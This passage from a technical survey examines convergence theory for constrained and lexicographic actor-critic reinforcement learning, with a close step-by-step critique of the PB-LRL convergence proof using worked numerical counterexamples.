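| 2 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 1.88 | 0.42 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 1.76 | 0.53 | 1.47 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 1.38 | 0.78 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

At first the speeds are similar, and after four updates x lags behind its target by 0.29. By update 1,000 the fast step is 20 times the slow one and the lag is below 0.001. By update one million the ratio is 200. The argument applies to this late stage and doesn't provide an estimate of how long a particular training run takes to reach it.

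Separate speeds can also make an unstable pair of updates stable. Vidyasagar gives the example of actor-critic methods whose combined differential equation is unstable at equal speeds but stable once the critic is fast enough. He also proves that the mean squared error falls faster than 1/n^c for every c below 1, compared with the best earlier bound of 1/n^(2/3) for the plain two-speed method. The proof assumes a single equilibrium that attracts every starting point exponentially fast, so it does not cover a neural network policy with several local optima.

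### Actor-critics with one objective

*The actor-critic algorithm as multi-time-scale stochastic approximation* (1997) applied the two-speed theory to reinforcement learning soon after Borkar's paper, with the critic as the fast variable. Konda and Tsitsiklis later proved convergence for an actor-critic whose critic learns from temporal-difference errors. In *Natural actor–critic algorithms*, Bhatnagar, Sutton and colleagues (2009) extended this result to four algorithms in which the actor also uses these errors.

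Bhatnagar and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and a policy that is differentiable in its parameters. They also assume that, under every policy, the agent can reach any state from any other and does not visit states in a fixed cycle. Their critic estimates a state's value as a weighted sum of features, which usually cannot match the true value in every state. The actor therefore follows a slightly wrong gradient and stops where that gradient is zero. For this reason, they prove convergence to a small neighbourhood of the local maxima, provided that the critic's approximation error is small.

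Their result is about the long-run average reward per step, while most of this literature uses discounted returns. Chow and colleagues describe a problem with discounted actor-critics in general. The exact gradient gives less weight to later steps, so with γ = 0.99 the hundredth step after the first should count about 37% as much as the first. An agent that runs its policy and updates after every step weights all steps equally, so its gradient estimate is biased. Chow and colleagues knew of no rigorous convergence proof for the usual discounted actor-critic with samples collected this way.

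### Adding a multiplier

Borkar extended the actor-critic to constraints in *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained Markov decision processes* (2005). His algorithm handles long-run average costs and stores its values in a table, without function approximation. The multiplier λ changes most slowly, so the policy has time to adapt to each new penalty. The analysis uses the envelope theorem from economics. When λ changes slightly, the best policy changes too, but this has no first-order effect on the Lagrangian L because the policy already maximizes it. The slope of the dual function is therefore the constraint's margin, J_1 − d, under the current best policy. As a result, the multiplier update descends the dual function even though it doesn't account for how the policy will respond.

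Bhatnagar (2010), in *An actor–critic algorithm with function approximation*, introduced the first constrained actor–critic algorithm that approximates the values, for discounted costs and several constraints. Its convergence proof avoids the sampling difficulty above because the algorithm estimates gradients by slightly perturbing the parameters and comparing the results. Bhatnagar and Lakshmanan proved convergence to a locally optimal solution for average costs in *An Online Actor–Critic Algorithm with Function Approximation for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2012). Both proofs describe what happens as the number of training steps goes to infinity. *Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic and Constrained Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2023) gave the first analysis of how many samples such an algorithm needs, again for average costs and with a critic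 that is linear in its features.

### Constraints on rare, costly outcomes

A constraint on average cost can allow rare disasters, such as the delivery robot's losses on ice. Chow and colleagues instead constrain the tail of the cost distribution, in one of two ways. A chance constraint limits the probability that the cost exceeds a given level. A constraint on the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) limits the average cost over the worst runs, for example the worst 1%. For the delivery robot, the CVaR at that level is 10, the full loss on an icy run, while the average cost over all runs is 0.1.

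To compute the CVaR, the algorithm also learns the cost level at which the tail begins. The policy gradient version updates this level fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest. The actor-critic version adds a critic that updates faster still, and its actor and critic also need the cost incurred so far in the current run as an input.

Chow and colleagues prove that the policy gradient version converges with probability one to a locally optimal policy, though a much better policy may exist elsewhere. The main assumptions are a smooth policy, a limit on the length of each run, step sizes that meet the conditions above, and the existence of a policy that strictly satisfies the constraint. They first show that the updates follow differential equations. They then use the Lagrangian to show that the limit is stable, conclude that it is a local saddle point, and infer that its policy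 is locally optimal.

The actor-critic theorem needs two further assumptions. The critic's error must tend to zero, which a weighted sum of a few fixed features usually cannot achieve. The samples must also come from the discounted distribution of states, which gives later steps less weight. The policy gradient version needs neither assumption but requires a lot of data, because only the runs in the tail provide information about how the policy affects the CVaR. In a test on when to buy goods at a fluctuating price, Chow and colleagues set the number of sampled runs to 500,000, with the worst 5% as the tail.

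### Reward constrained policy optimisation

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) introduced RCPO, an algorithm that maximises reward while keeping an expected cost below a fixed threshold. At every step, RCPO subtracts the cost, scaled by a multiplier λ, from the reward, and a single critic learns the value of this penalised reward. The critic learns fastest, the actor more slowly and λ slowest. Skalse and colleagues later used RCPO as a baseline for their own algorithm.

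The constraint can be on an average, such as the mean torque of a robot's motors, or on the probability of a crash, as well as on a discounted sum. A critic cannot learn such averages and probabilities directly from one step to the next, so RCPO trains the actor and critic on the discounted sum of costs as a substitute. It still updates the multiplier using the original constraint, measured over complete runs.

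RCPO converges with probability one to a policy that satisfies the constraint if every local minimum of the discounted cost also satisfies the constraint. Tessler and colleagues illustrate this assumption with the torque limit. A robot that applies no torque stays within the limit, so the theorem holds if gradient descent on the cost can reach that policy from any starting point.

The assumption fails if a robot has learned to take a rough path when a smooth one exists elsewhere, and every small change to its policy makes the ride rougher. If the rough path exceeds the limit, no penalty is large enough to move the robot off it. Tessler and colleagues write that in such cases the algorithm is guaranteed only to reach some stationary point, which may violate the constraint. Even when the assumption holds, the theorem does not guarantee a high reward, because the motionless robot also meets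 the torque limit.

RCPO's experiments do not follow its theory closely. The theorem requires the critic to learn faster than the actor, but in both sets of tests the actor's learning rate was twice the critic's. The multiplier's learning rate was far lower than both, as the theorem requires, but it hardly decreased during training in the robot tests. The mean torque was supposed to stay below 25%, but it ended between 25.2% and 26.7% in three of the six robot tasks and below the limit in the other three.

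### Safety during training

None of these theorems limits how unsafe the agent is while it learns. If the multiplier starts at zero, it can rise only while the policy violates the constraint. In the example with the curved objective, x exceeds its limit of 1 from the first update and is still slightly above it at update 1,000.

The violations can last a long time. In the two-action task, the multiplier has to rise from 0 to 10 before the penalty is strong enough. The largest possible safety shortfall is 0.08, so with a constant step of 0.01, each update raises the multiplier by at most 0.0008, and the agent must violate the constraint for at least 12,500 updates. In a simulator, these violations waste only computing time, but a robot learning among people would take the less safe action in most of its runs.

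A high initial multiplier would reduce the early violations, but Tessler and colleagues warn that with a large penalty, an agent may at first learn only to satisfy the constraint and quickly settle in a poor local optimum. They suggest combining RCPO with constrained policy optimisation, which aims to satisfy the constraints throughout training, but leave this to future work. Skalse and colleagues likewise write that their algorithms learn a policy that is safe in the limit but do not guarantee safety during training.

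## The 2022 policy-gradient algorithm

Skalse and colleagues' policy-based lexicographic reinforcement learning (PB-LRL) algorithm addresses the chain of constrained problems from 2015 without a model of the environment. It trains a single policy, with one critic and one Lagrange multiplier for each reward. Each training step moves the policy along a weighted sum of the objectives' gradients, with weights determined by the multipliers and the step sizes.

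Lewis Hammond, the second author, had already helped develop a two-level version in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021). Its agents had to complete a task stated in formal logic with the highest possible probability and, among equally reliable policies, choose an efficient one. They found each update direction by solving two fitting problems in order of priority, minimising the first loss on a fast timescale and the second more slowly, while a multiplier held the first at its minimum. PB-LRL applies this idea to the training objectives themselves, extends it to any number of them and adds slack.

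### One constrained problem per objective

Suppose that training has already optimised the policy for objectives 1 to i − 1, and let k_j be the value of K_j that it reached. For objective i, the problem is to

maximise K_i(θ) subject to K_j(θ) ≥ k_j − τ for every j < i.

The Lagrangian adds each constraint's margin, weighted by its multiplier:

L_i(θ, λ) = K_i(θ) + Σ_{j<i} λ_j (K_j(θ) − k_j + τ)

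The policy climbs L_i and the multipliers descend it:

θ ← Γ[ θ + β^i ( ∇K_i(θ) + Σ_{j<i} λ_j ∇K_j(θ) ) ]

λ_j ← max(0, λ_j + η(k_j − τ − K_j(θ)))

β^i is the policy's step size for level i, and η is the multipliers' step size. The superscripts are labels, not powers. Γ keeps the parameters within a fixed region. With two objectives, the updates resemble those of RCPO, except that the limit on safety is k_1 − τ instead of a threshold fixed in advance.

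The published listing by Skalse and colleagues starts with η = η^0 and then repeats five steps:

1. Take an action and observe the next state and all m rewards.
2. For each objective i, check whether the estimate of K_i has converged. If it has not, set k_i to the current estimate. If it has, leave k_i alone and set η to η^i.
3. Update critic i with step size α, and update λ_i.
4. After going through all the objectives, update θ once.
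5. Continue from the next state, or from a new starting state if the run has ended.

The reference value k_i follows K_i during training and stays fixed after convergence. Before convergence, k_i − K_i(θ) is zero, so the multiplier changes by −ητ. A multiplier that starts at zero therefore stays at zero until its objective has converged.

The listing gives no test for convergence, so implementers have to choose one. Stopping too early makes the reference value too low, as in the earlier example, and noise can also distort it. Skalse and colleagues used batches of 32 samples in two of their three safety environments. If safety varied between independent samples with a standard deviation of 0.05, a reference value from one such batch would typically be off by about 0.009, nearly half of a slack of 0.02. Averaging over 100 batches would reduce the error to about 0.0009.

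The slack τ_t must stay positive to preserve Slater's condition, and Skalse and colleagues also require it to shrink faster than β^m, the policy's smallest step size. If β^2 = t^(−0.85) is the smallest, then τ_t = t^(−0.9) shrinks fast enough. That slack falls below 0.02 by update 78 and is about 0.000004 after a million updates. In the earlier example of maximising x while holding −x² near its peak, a slack of 0.000004 requires a weight of about 250 on the constraint. A designer who wants to give up a fixed amount of safety has to keep τ constant, which violates the theorem's conditions.

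### Training all levels at once

An agent could solve the levels one after another. Skalse and colleagues agree that this would give a correct solution, but expect it to be slow when many policies are optimal for the higher objectives. A robot trained only to avoid collisions might learn to stand still in a corner, and would then have to learn to make deliveries starting from that policy. If it trains on both objectives from the start, the delivery reward can guide its choice among equally safe policies.

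Their own comparison only weakly supports this argument. They ran both versions in CartSafe, where an agent balances a pole on a cart and incurs a cost when the cart leaves a safe region. The two versions reached similar costs, and the authors judged that the overall effect on performance was not that large.

To train all levels together, PB-LRL adds up their policy updates. For three objectives, the gradients receive these weights:

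| | ∇K_1 | ∇K_2 | ∇K_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | β^1 | 0 | 0 |
| Level 2 | λ_1β^2 | β^2 | 0 |
| Level 3 | λ_1β^3 | λ_2β^3 | β^3 |
| Total | β^1 + λ_1(β^2 + β^3) | β^2 + λ_2β^3 | β^3 |

In general, objective i receives the weight

c^i = β^i + λ_i Σ_{j>i} β^j

and the whole policy update becomes θ ← Γ[ θ + Σ_i c^i ∇K_i(θ) ].

Each step is therefore an ordinary weighted sum. Unlike the fixed weights that failed in the two-action task, these weights change during training as the step sizes shrink and the multipliers respond to the constraints. Existing policy gradient code needs few changes beyond extra critics and a routine that computes the c^i.

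The sum also relies on every level using the same multiplier for a given objective. Ten levels solved separately would need 45 multipliers, one for each pair of a level and a higher-priority objective. PB-LRL needs nine, one for each objective except the last, whose multiplier has no effect.

### LA2C and LPPO

Skalse and colleagues test two versions of PB-LRL, lexicographic A2C (LA2C) and lexicographic PPO (LPPO). With a single reward, these reduce to ordinary A2C and PPO. Both use the advantage A_i(s, a), which is how much better action a is for objective i than the policy's average action in state s. The temporal-difference error of critic i is an estimate of this advantage.

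LA2C uses the training objective

K_i = E[ log π(a | s; θ) A_i(s, a) ].

Because log π is the same for every objective, the combined gradient is the average of [∇ log π · Σ c^i A_i]. An implementer can compute one advantage per reward, take their sum weighted by c^i, and pass the result to standard A2C code.

LPPO replaces log π with the ratio of the new to the old probability of the action, and subtracts a penalty:

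K_i = E[ (π(a | s; θ) / π(a | s; θ_old)) A_i(s, a) − κD ]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the new and old policies differ in state s, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. In the combined objective, the penalty's weight is κ times the sum of the c^i. A rising multiplier therefore increases both the weight on safety and the penalty for changing the policy.

These expressions give useful gradients, but their values do not track the return, which is a problem for the constraints. In the two-action task, safety is 1 at p = 0, 0.95 at p = 0.5 and 0.9 at p = 1. With an exact critic, however, the LA2C expression for safety is zero at p = 0.5 and tends to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The LPPO expression is zero at the start of every batch, whatever the policy, because the average advantage under the current policy is zero. Apart from the penalty, it measures how much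 safety has changed since the batch began.

Suppose an agent applied the LPPO constraint literally, with a reference value of 0 and a slack of 0.02. If we ignore the penalty, a batch that raises p by 0.2 lowers safety by 0.02 and just satisfies the constraint. Five such batches take p from 0 to 1 and safety from 1 to 0.9 without violating the constraint. An implementer can prevent this by updating the multiplier with an estimated return, such as the critic's average value for the starting states, and keeping the expressions above for the gradients. RCPO makes a similar distinction by updating its multiplier from the original constraint.

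### The order of the step sizes

All step sizes must lie between 0 and 1 and meet the two usual conditions on their sums. They must also satisfy

β^i/α → 0, η^i/β^i → 0 and β^i/η^(i−1) → 0.

From fastest to slowest, the rates are therefore α, β^1, η^1, β^2, η^2, ..., β^m, η^m, so the two-speed argument applies to each neighbouring pair. The initial rate η^0 must also be faster than β^1, but it can share α's schedule because no condition requires either to be faster than the other.

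For two objectives, powers of the update number t meet all these conditions:

| Step size | Formula | At t = 1,000 | At t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics, α | t^(−0.55) | 0.022 | 0.00050 |
| Policy, level 1, β^1 | t^(−0.65) | 0.011 | 0.00013 |
| Multipliers, η^1 | t^(−0.75) | 0.0056 | 0.000032 |
| Policy, level 2, β^2 | t^(−0.85) | 0.0028 | 0.0000079 |
| Multipliers, η^2 | t^(−0.95) | 0.0014 | 0.0000020 |

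Neighbouring rates differ by a factor of t^0.1, which is 2 after a thousand updates, 4 after a million, and 10 after ten billion.

With ten objectives, the algorithm needs 21 ordered learning rates, with exponents above 0.5 and at most 1. If the exponents are evenly spaced, neighbouring rates differ by a factor of t^(1/42) after t updates, which is about 1.4 after a million updates. A factor of 10 would take 10^42 updates, far more than any training run could perform.

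In a long ranking, the objectives at the bottom also have little room to move. In this schedule, the step sizes for the tenth objective add up to about 17 over the first million updates, compared with about 1,140 for the first objective. Nearly half of that 17 comes from the first thousand updates, when the higher objectives have had little time to converge. The nine million updates after the first million add only 3.3.

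### The two-action task, step by step

To see what this order does in a finite run, let the policy's parameter be p itself, with Γ keeping it between 0 and 1, and let K_1 and K_2 be the exact returns. The slope of K_1 is then −0.1 and that of K_2 is 1. Each update changes p by

β^2 − 0.1(β^1 + λ_1β^2).

The policy moves towards the quick action while the weight on safety is less than 10 times the weight on reward. The ratio of safety weight to reward weight is c^1/c^2 = β^1/β^2 + λ_1. The table shows the two-objective schedule starting from p = 0.5 and λ_1 = 0.

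| Update | Relative weight on safety | Change in p before Γ | p after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.9 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | +0.0017 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 200,000 | 11.5 | −0.0000046 | 0.70 |
| 333,000 | 12.7 | −0.0000055 | 0 |

Although safety has priority, the agent always takes the quick action for the first 100,000 updates. The safety multiplier does not correct this, because it stays at zero until K_1 converges. K_1 stays at exactly 0.9 during these updates, so a convergence test that checks for a flat curve would wrongly record 0.9 as the reference value. With a slack of 0.02, the constraint would then be K_1 ≥ 0.88, which every policy satisfies.

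A constant factor in the step size removes most of the delay. With β^2 = 0.05t^(−0.85), the order of the step sizes is unchanged, but p starts falling at the first update and reaches 0 at the 35th. Changing the units has a similar effect: if the designer measures safety in percent, its slope becomes −10 and p drops to 0 on the first update. The theorem applies equally to all three cases because its conditions concern only the limit.

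The agent does not use its slack under any of these schedules. The ratio β^1/β^2 keeps growing, so the relative weight on safety eventually stays above 10 even with a multiplier of zero. The policy then remains at p = 0, which is correct under strict lexicographic order. A designer who wanted to trade 0.02 of safety for a reward of 0.2 would not get that trade, even with τ fixed at 0.02.

The multiplier has a visible effect if the step sizes are constant, which breaks the theorem's conditions. Let β^1 = 0.2, η^1 = 0.1 and β^2 = 0.05, and suppose K_1 has converged at p = 0, so that k_1 = 1. With τ = 0.02, the updates are

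p ← p + 0.03 − 0.005λ_1 and λ_1 ← max(0, λ_1 + 0.01p − 0.002),

with p again kept between 0 and 1. Each update uses the old values of both variables.

| Update | p | Safety | λ_1 | Relative weight on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.997 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.994 | 0 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 0.976 | 0.0001 | 4.0 |
| 34 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| 771 | 1 | 0.9 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
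| 993 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 7.1 | 11.1 |
| 1,580 | 0 | 1 | 6.0 | 10.0 |

The policy violates its safety limit within eight updates and always takes the quick action from update 34. The multiplier takes more than 700 further updates to reach 6, which brings the relative weight to 10. It then overshoots because it keeps rising until p falls below 0.2. From about update 1,580, p swings between 0 and about 0.4 roughly every 890 updates. Safety averages 0.98, as the designer intended, but an agent whose training stops at a random moment could have any safety between 0.96 and 1.

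### Choosing the rates in practice

The paper's experiments do not show which step sizes work. Skalse and colleagues used Adam, a standard optimiser, with a learning rate of 0.001 in two safety environments and 0.01 in the third. They list the slack for their value-based algorithm but give no values for β^i, η^i or τ_t, and they refer readers to their public code for further documentation. Readers cannot tell from the paper alone whether the experiments followed the order that the theorem requires.

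Adam also changes the effect of the step sizes. If an implementer passes the weighted sum to Adam, it divides each gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so scaling all the weights c^i by the same factor has little effect on the policy's steps. The ratios between the weights still matter, but the steps shrink only if Adam's own learning rate falls, not when every β^i does.

Other constrained methods often use simpler settings. The example code in *Lagrangian Methods*, from the documentation of the safe reinforcement learning library SafePO, starts the multiplier at 0.001 and uses a single learning rate of 0.035 for it. It also divides the combined advantage by 1 + λ, so that a large multiplier does not enlarge the policy's steps. Plain PB-LRL has no such correction. In the last example, c^1 rises from 0.2 to about 0.56 as λ_1 grows to 7.1. Dividing all the c^i by their sum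 would keep the total weight constant without changing their ratios.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues ran LPPO as a baseline in *LPPG-RL* (2025) and found that it always stopped at a local optimum in their tasks with two goals. They blamed its many hyperparameters, which sometimes require a grid search. They also objected that the designer has to set the tolerances to suit the scale of the rewards, which takes prior knowledge and repeated tuning. Trying three values for each of the five rates in a two-objective problem takes 243 training runs, and doing the same for the 21 rates in a ten-objective problem would take more than ten billion.

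## The convergence proof, tested step by step

Theorem 3, Skalse and colleagues' main result on PB-LRL, extends convergence guarantees from a single reward to any number of ranked rewards. The proof solves the chain of constrained problems one level at a time, treating each level as a two-timescale problem. Several steps of the proof fail on small examples. Some of these steps can be repaired, and most of the failures matter more to a designer who wants a fixed slack than to one who wants strict priority.

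### What the theorem states

Let Θ_m^ε be the set of network parameters whose policies are optimal within the slacks ε_i for all m returns. Skalse and colleagues assume that the rewards are bounded, that the policy is twice continuously differentiable in its parameters θ, and that every K_i has the same form, for example all A2C or all PPO. They also assume that each critic settles at some limit if θ is held fixed. The theorem is then a conditional:

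If lim E[θ] ∈ Θ_1^ε with one reward, then lim E[θ] ∈ Θ_m^ε with m rewards.

The limit is over the number of training steps. A second version replaces Θ_m^ε with a set of local optima, where the policy at each level only has to be the best among its neighbours.

The ε_i in this theorem measure approximation error from the limits of what the policy and critic networks can represent. The designer does not choose them as an allowed loss, because the training slack τ_t must shrink to zero. The theorem therefore concerns strict lexicographic order, up to the networks' errors. It gives no rate of convergence, so it does not limit how badly the policy can behave during a finite run.

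The expectation in the formula also weakens the claim. Suppose a policy has one parameter, θ, and takes the quick action with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). If θ is 10 for a fifth of the time and −10 for the rest, its average is −6, which gives p = 0.002, but the policy takes the quick action about 20% of the time. The two corollaries below make the stronger claim that the policy itself converges almost surely.

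### The induction

The proof handles the objectives in order of priority.

1. **Critics.** They learn fastest, so θ and the multipliers look fixed to them, and each critic settles at the limit that the theorem assumes.
2. **First objective.** L_1 is just K_1, with no constraints. The problem is the same as with a single reward, and the policy converges by assumption.
3. **Policy at level i.** Suppose that the policy has converged on objectives 1 to i − 1, so that their reference values k_j are fixed. With the multipliers λ also treated as fixed, the updates follow dθ/dT = Γ(∇L_i(θ, λ)), and the policy climbs to a stationary point θ*(λ). Skalse and colleagues argue that this point must be a maximum of L_i.
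4. **Multipliers at level i.** On their slower clock the policy always looks settled, so they descend L_i(θ*(λ), λ). L_i is convex in λ, and the multipliers reach a minimum λ*. The pair (θ*, λ*) is then a saddle point.
5. **Size of the error.** The duality gap limits how far this saddle point can be from the solution of the constrained problem. The induction then moves on to level i + 1.

The last step gives the formula

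ε_i = ε_θ · (R_i + ΛR/(1 − γ)) + ε_w + lim τ_t.

Here ε_θ is the policy network's error in representing action probabilities, ε_w is the critic's error, R_i is the largest reward for objective i, and R is the largest reward for the objectives above it. Λ is the sum of the multipliers for a slightly stricter version of the problem. τ_t converges to zero. The bracketed expression follows the bound of Paternain and colleagues for a single constrained problem, except that R_i is missing a factor of 1/(1 − γ).

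The critic's term should be twice as large. Suppose two policies have true returns of 1 and 0.81, and the critic estimates them at 0.9 and 0.91. Each estimate is off by 0.1, but an agent that chooses the policy with the higher estimate picks the second one and loses 0.19.

Step 4 also requires the multipliers to learn at the rate η^i, which is slower than the policy's rate at the same level, β^i. The published listing switches to η^i only once K_i has converged. Until then the multipliers use η^(i−1), which is faster than β^i, so they learn faster than the policy during the period that step 4 describes. An implementer can correct this by switching to η^i as soon as objective i − 1 has converged.

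### The guarantees for LA2C and LPPO

Theorem 3 needs a convergence result for a single reward to start from. Skalse and colleagues supply one for each of their two algorithms.

For LA2C, the critic must be a weighted sum of features, learned from temporal-difference errors. The conditions are:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the rewards are bounded.
- Under every policy, the agent can reach any state from any other.
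- The action probabilities are twice continuously differentiable in θ.
- The features are linearly independent, and no weighted sum of them gives the same value in every state.

LA2C then converges almost surely to a local lexicographic optimum, within ε. The condition on constant values comes from the theory of long-run average rewards, where state values are defined only up to a constant. Taken literally, it excludes even a table with one entry per state. For discounted returns, Skalse and colleagues write that Bhatnagar and colleagues' average-reward proof adapts readily if the updates are properly discounted. This is a substantial requirement because the usual way of collecting samples does not discount the updates.

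For LPPO, the guarantee is global. The policy takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(f(s, a)/χ), where χ is a temperature, and two-layer networks represent both f and the critics. The conditions are:

- The set of states is compact, there are finitely many actions, and the rewards are bounded.
- The networks use ReLU units and start from specified random weights.
- The critic networks can represent the true action values of every policy.
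- No policy concentrates its visits near a plane through the origin in the space of state-action pairs.
- The samples come from the discounted distribution of states.

LPPO then converges almost surely to within ε of a global lexicographic optimum, and ε tends to zero as the networks become wider, provided the penalty coefficient κ is above 1.

The condition on planes excludes every task with finitely many states. If the agent visits a single state-action pair with positive probability, some plane through the origin contains that pair and therefore has positive probability too. A fixed starting state causes the same problem. The global guarantee therefore applies only to continuous state spaces with a spread-out starting distribution, and neither corollary, read literally, covers the two-action task.

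The condition on κ looks too weak. After K rounds of training, the bound in the proof has the form

(log|A| + M Σ(κ_k^(−2) + e_k)) / ((1 − γ) Σ κ_k^(−1)),

where |A| is the number of actions, M is a constant and e_k is the networks' error in round k. With a constant κ and perfect networks, this tends to M/(κ(1 − γ)) instead of zero. If κ grows like the square root of k, the bound does tend to zero. It also limits the expected loss of a policy drawn at random from the whole run, which is a weaker statement than convergence of the last policy.

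### A weighted sum can have bad stationary points

In step 3, the policy stops where the gradient of L_i is zero, and Skalse and colleagues use invexity to show that this point is a maximum. A differentiable function is invex if and only if each of its stationary points is a global minimum (Nishioka, 2025, *Revisiting Invex Functions*). For maximisation, the sign is reversed. They argue that K_1 must be invex because gradient ascent on it finds an optimum, that the other K_i are invex because they have the same form, and that L_i is invex because it is a weighted sum of the K_i.

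The last inference is false in general. A counterexample is the pair of functions log(1 + x²) and log(1 + (x − 10)²), both to be minimised. Each has only one stationary point, its global minimum, which is at x = 0 for the first and x = 10 for the second. Their sum also has a stationary point at x = 5, where the slopes 10/26 and −10/26 cancel, but this is a local maximum with a value of 6.52. The sum's minima are near x = 0.1 and x = 9.9, where its value is 4.61.

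Noise would soon push a learning agent off the point at x = 5, but unequal weights create a local minimum where it can get stuck. With a weight of 2 on the first function, the weighted sum has a local minimum of 9.19 near x = 9.8 and a global minimum of 4.61 near x = 0.05. Gradient descent from x = 10 converges to the local minimum. If the weight is a multiplier that keeps rising while the constraint is violated, that minimum disappears once the weight passes about 4.6. The proof does not ensure that such minima disappear in other problems.

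The step can be repaired when all the returns use the same discount factor. The weighted sum is then

J_i + Σ λ_j J_j = E[ Σ_t γ^t (r_i + Σ λ_j r_j) ],

which is the return of a single summed reward. For fixed multipliers, the policy at level i faces an ordinary one-reward task. The conditions of both corollaries require only that the reward is bounded, so a convergence result for one reward applies to the summed reward as well, and invexity is no longer needed. For LA2C the gradient of L_i is exactly the A2C gradient for the summed reward. For LPPO it is the PPO gradient with a larger penalty coefficient, κ(1 + Σ λ_j).

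Nishioka's results suggest why returns behave better than the two logarithms. A function f is invex if some kernel function η(x, y) satisfies f(y) − f(x) ≥ ∇f(x) · η(x, y) for all x and y. If several functions share a kernel, every non-negative weighted sum of them is invex. In the two-action task with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), both returns share the kernel (p′ − p)/(p(1 − p)), where p′ is the probability at the new point. Multiplying this kernel by the slope of J_2, which is p(1 − p), gives p′ − p, the exact change in J_2, and the same calculation gives the exact change in J_1.

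### What remains when discounts differ

Skalse and colleagues allow each reward to have its own discount factor, and then the repair fails. Suppose that an agent in a room can stay or leave for good, and that it leaves with probability q at each step. Every step in the room costs 1 on the first objective, with a discount of 0.5, and earns 1 on the second, with a discount of 0.9. The returns are

J_1 = −1/(1 − 0.5(1 − q)) and J_2 = 1/(1 − 0.9(1 − q)).

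Each return changes steadily with q, so neither has a bad stationary point. Their weighted sum with λ = 5 does:

| Probability of leaving, q | J_1 | J_2 | J_2 + 5J_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 10 | 0 |
| 1/3 | −1.5 | 2.5 | −5 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −4 |

An agent that starts with q above 1/3 climbs to q = 1 and stays there, although q = 0 scores higher.

The duality step fails too. The best J_1 is −1, so a slack of 0.5 requires J_1 ≥ −1.5. The best policy of this kind has q = 1/3 and J_2 = 2.5. The dual function has a minimum of 5.5, at λ = 9, so the duality gap is 3 even though the policy has no representation error. The agent could reach 5.5 by tossing a coin once, at the start, and then either leaving immediately or staying forever, but it would need memory because its action in the room would depend on the coin. Gradient ascent also cannot hold the policy at q = 1/3, because that point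 is a minimum of the Lagrangian at λ = 5.

When objectives have different discounts, the best policy typically needs memory. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that chooses between work and play at every step. Work earns 0.3 with a discount of 0.9, and play earns 0.5 with a discount of 0.5. Always working is worth 3.00, while playing once and then working forever is worth 3.20. A policy that plays with a fixed probability x is worth 3 − 2x, so without memory the agent can do no better than 3.00. If it re-plans at every step, it always plays and gets 1.00.

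No ordinary reward can replace the weighted sum in Pitis's example, because an ordinary reward always has an optimal policy without memory, as *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out. *Markov decision models with weighted discounted criteria* (1994) had already reported that even a problem with finitely many states and actions may have no near-optimal policy that ignores time. However, according to *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards*, whenever the constraints can be met, some optimal policy randomizes and depends on time for only a limited number of steps, after which it is fixed and deterministic.

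The problem is smaller for strict priority. With zero slack in the room task, the agent must leave at once, and any λ of at least 9 makes leaving at once the best policy. A designer who wants a fixed slack should use one discount factor for all objectives, or give the policy a clock or a memory.

### Multipliers that grow as the slack shrinks

Steps 4 and 5 assume that the multipliers have a finite limit. This assumption fails in the earlier example of a curved objective, with K_1 = −x² and K_2 = x. The solution with slack τ is x = √τ, and its multiplier, 1/(2√τ), grows without bound as τ shrinks to zero.

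The theorem requires the slack τ_t to tend to zero, and zero slack is the one case where no finite multiplier works. Slater's condition holds at every step because τ_t is positive, but it fails in the limit.

Finite MDPs avoid this difficulty when the policy can be any stochastic policy and the discounts are equal. Each level is then a linear program, and the best J_2 is a piecewise linear function of the slack, with a finite slope at zero. In the two-action task, the slope is 10 for every slack below 0.1. At zero slack, any multiplier of 10 or more works, even though Slater's condition fails.

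*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a general bound that covers both cases. If some policy meets the constraint with a margin ξ, the best multiplier is at most the optimal policy's reward gain over that policy, divided by ξ. In the two-action task, the careful policy has a margin of τ and the optimal policy gains 10τ over it, so the bound is 10 at any slack. In the curved example, the gain is √τ and the bound is 1/√τ, twice the true multiplier.

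Tasks with continuous states can behave like the curved example even with only two actions. Suppose an agent sees a hazard level s, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and can act quickly or carefully. Acting quickly earns 1 and reduces safety by s. With a small slack τ, the best policy acts quickly whenever s is below some level u. On average, it earns u and reduces safety by u²/2, so u = √(2τ) and the multiplier is 1/√(2τ). This is about 7 at τ = 0.01 and 71 at τ = 0.0001. The global guarantee for LPPO is for continuous state spaces, so its proof cannot simply assume that the multipliers are bounded. The repaired step 3 also needs bounded multipliers, because the summed reward is bounded only if they are.

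The multiplier can also grow too slowly to keep up with the shrinking slack. In the curved example, suppose the slack is t^(−0.9), the multiplier's learning rate is t^(−0.95), and x is always at its best value for the current multiplier and never exceeds 1. After a million updates, the slack requires a multiplier of about 250, but it has only reached about 2.3, so x is about 0.2 instead of 0.002. Both x and the slack still tend to zero, so the policy converges to the correct limit even though the multiplier does not converge.

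The network's representation error causes a further problem in step 5. The Λ in the error formula comes from a problem in which every constraint is stricter by

ξ = ε_θ R/(1 − γ).

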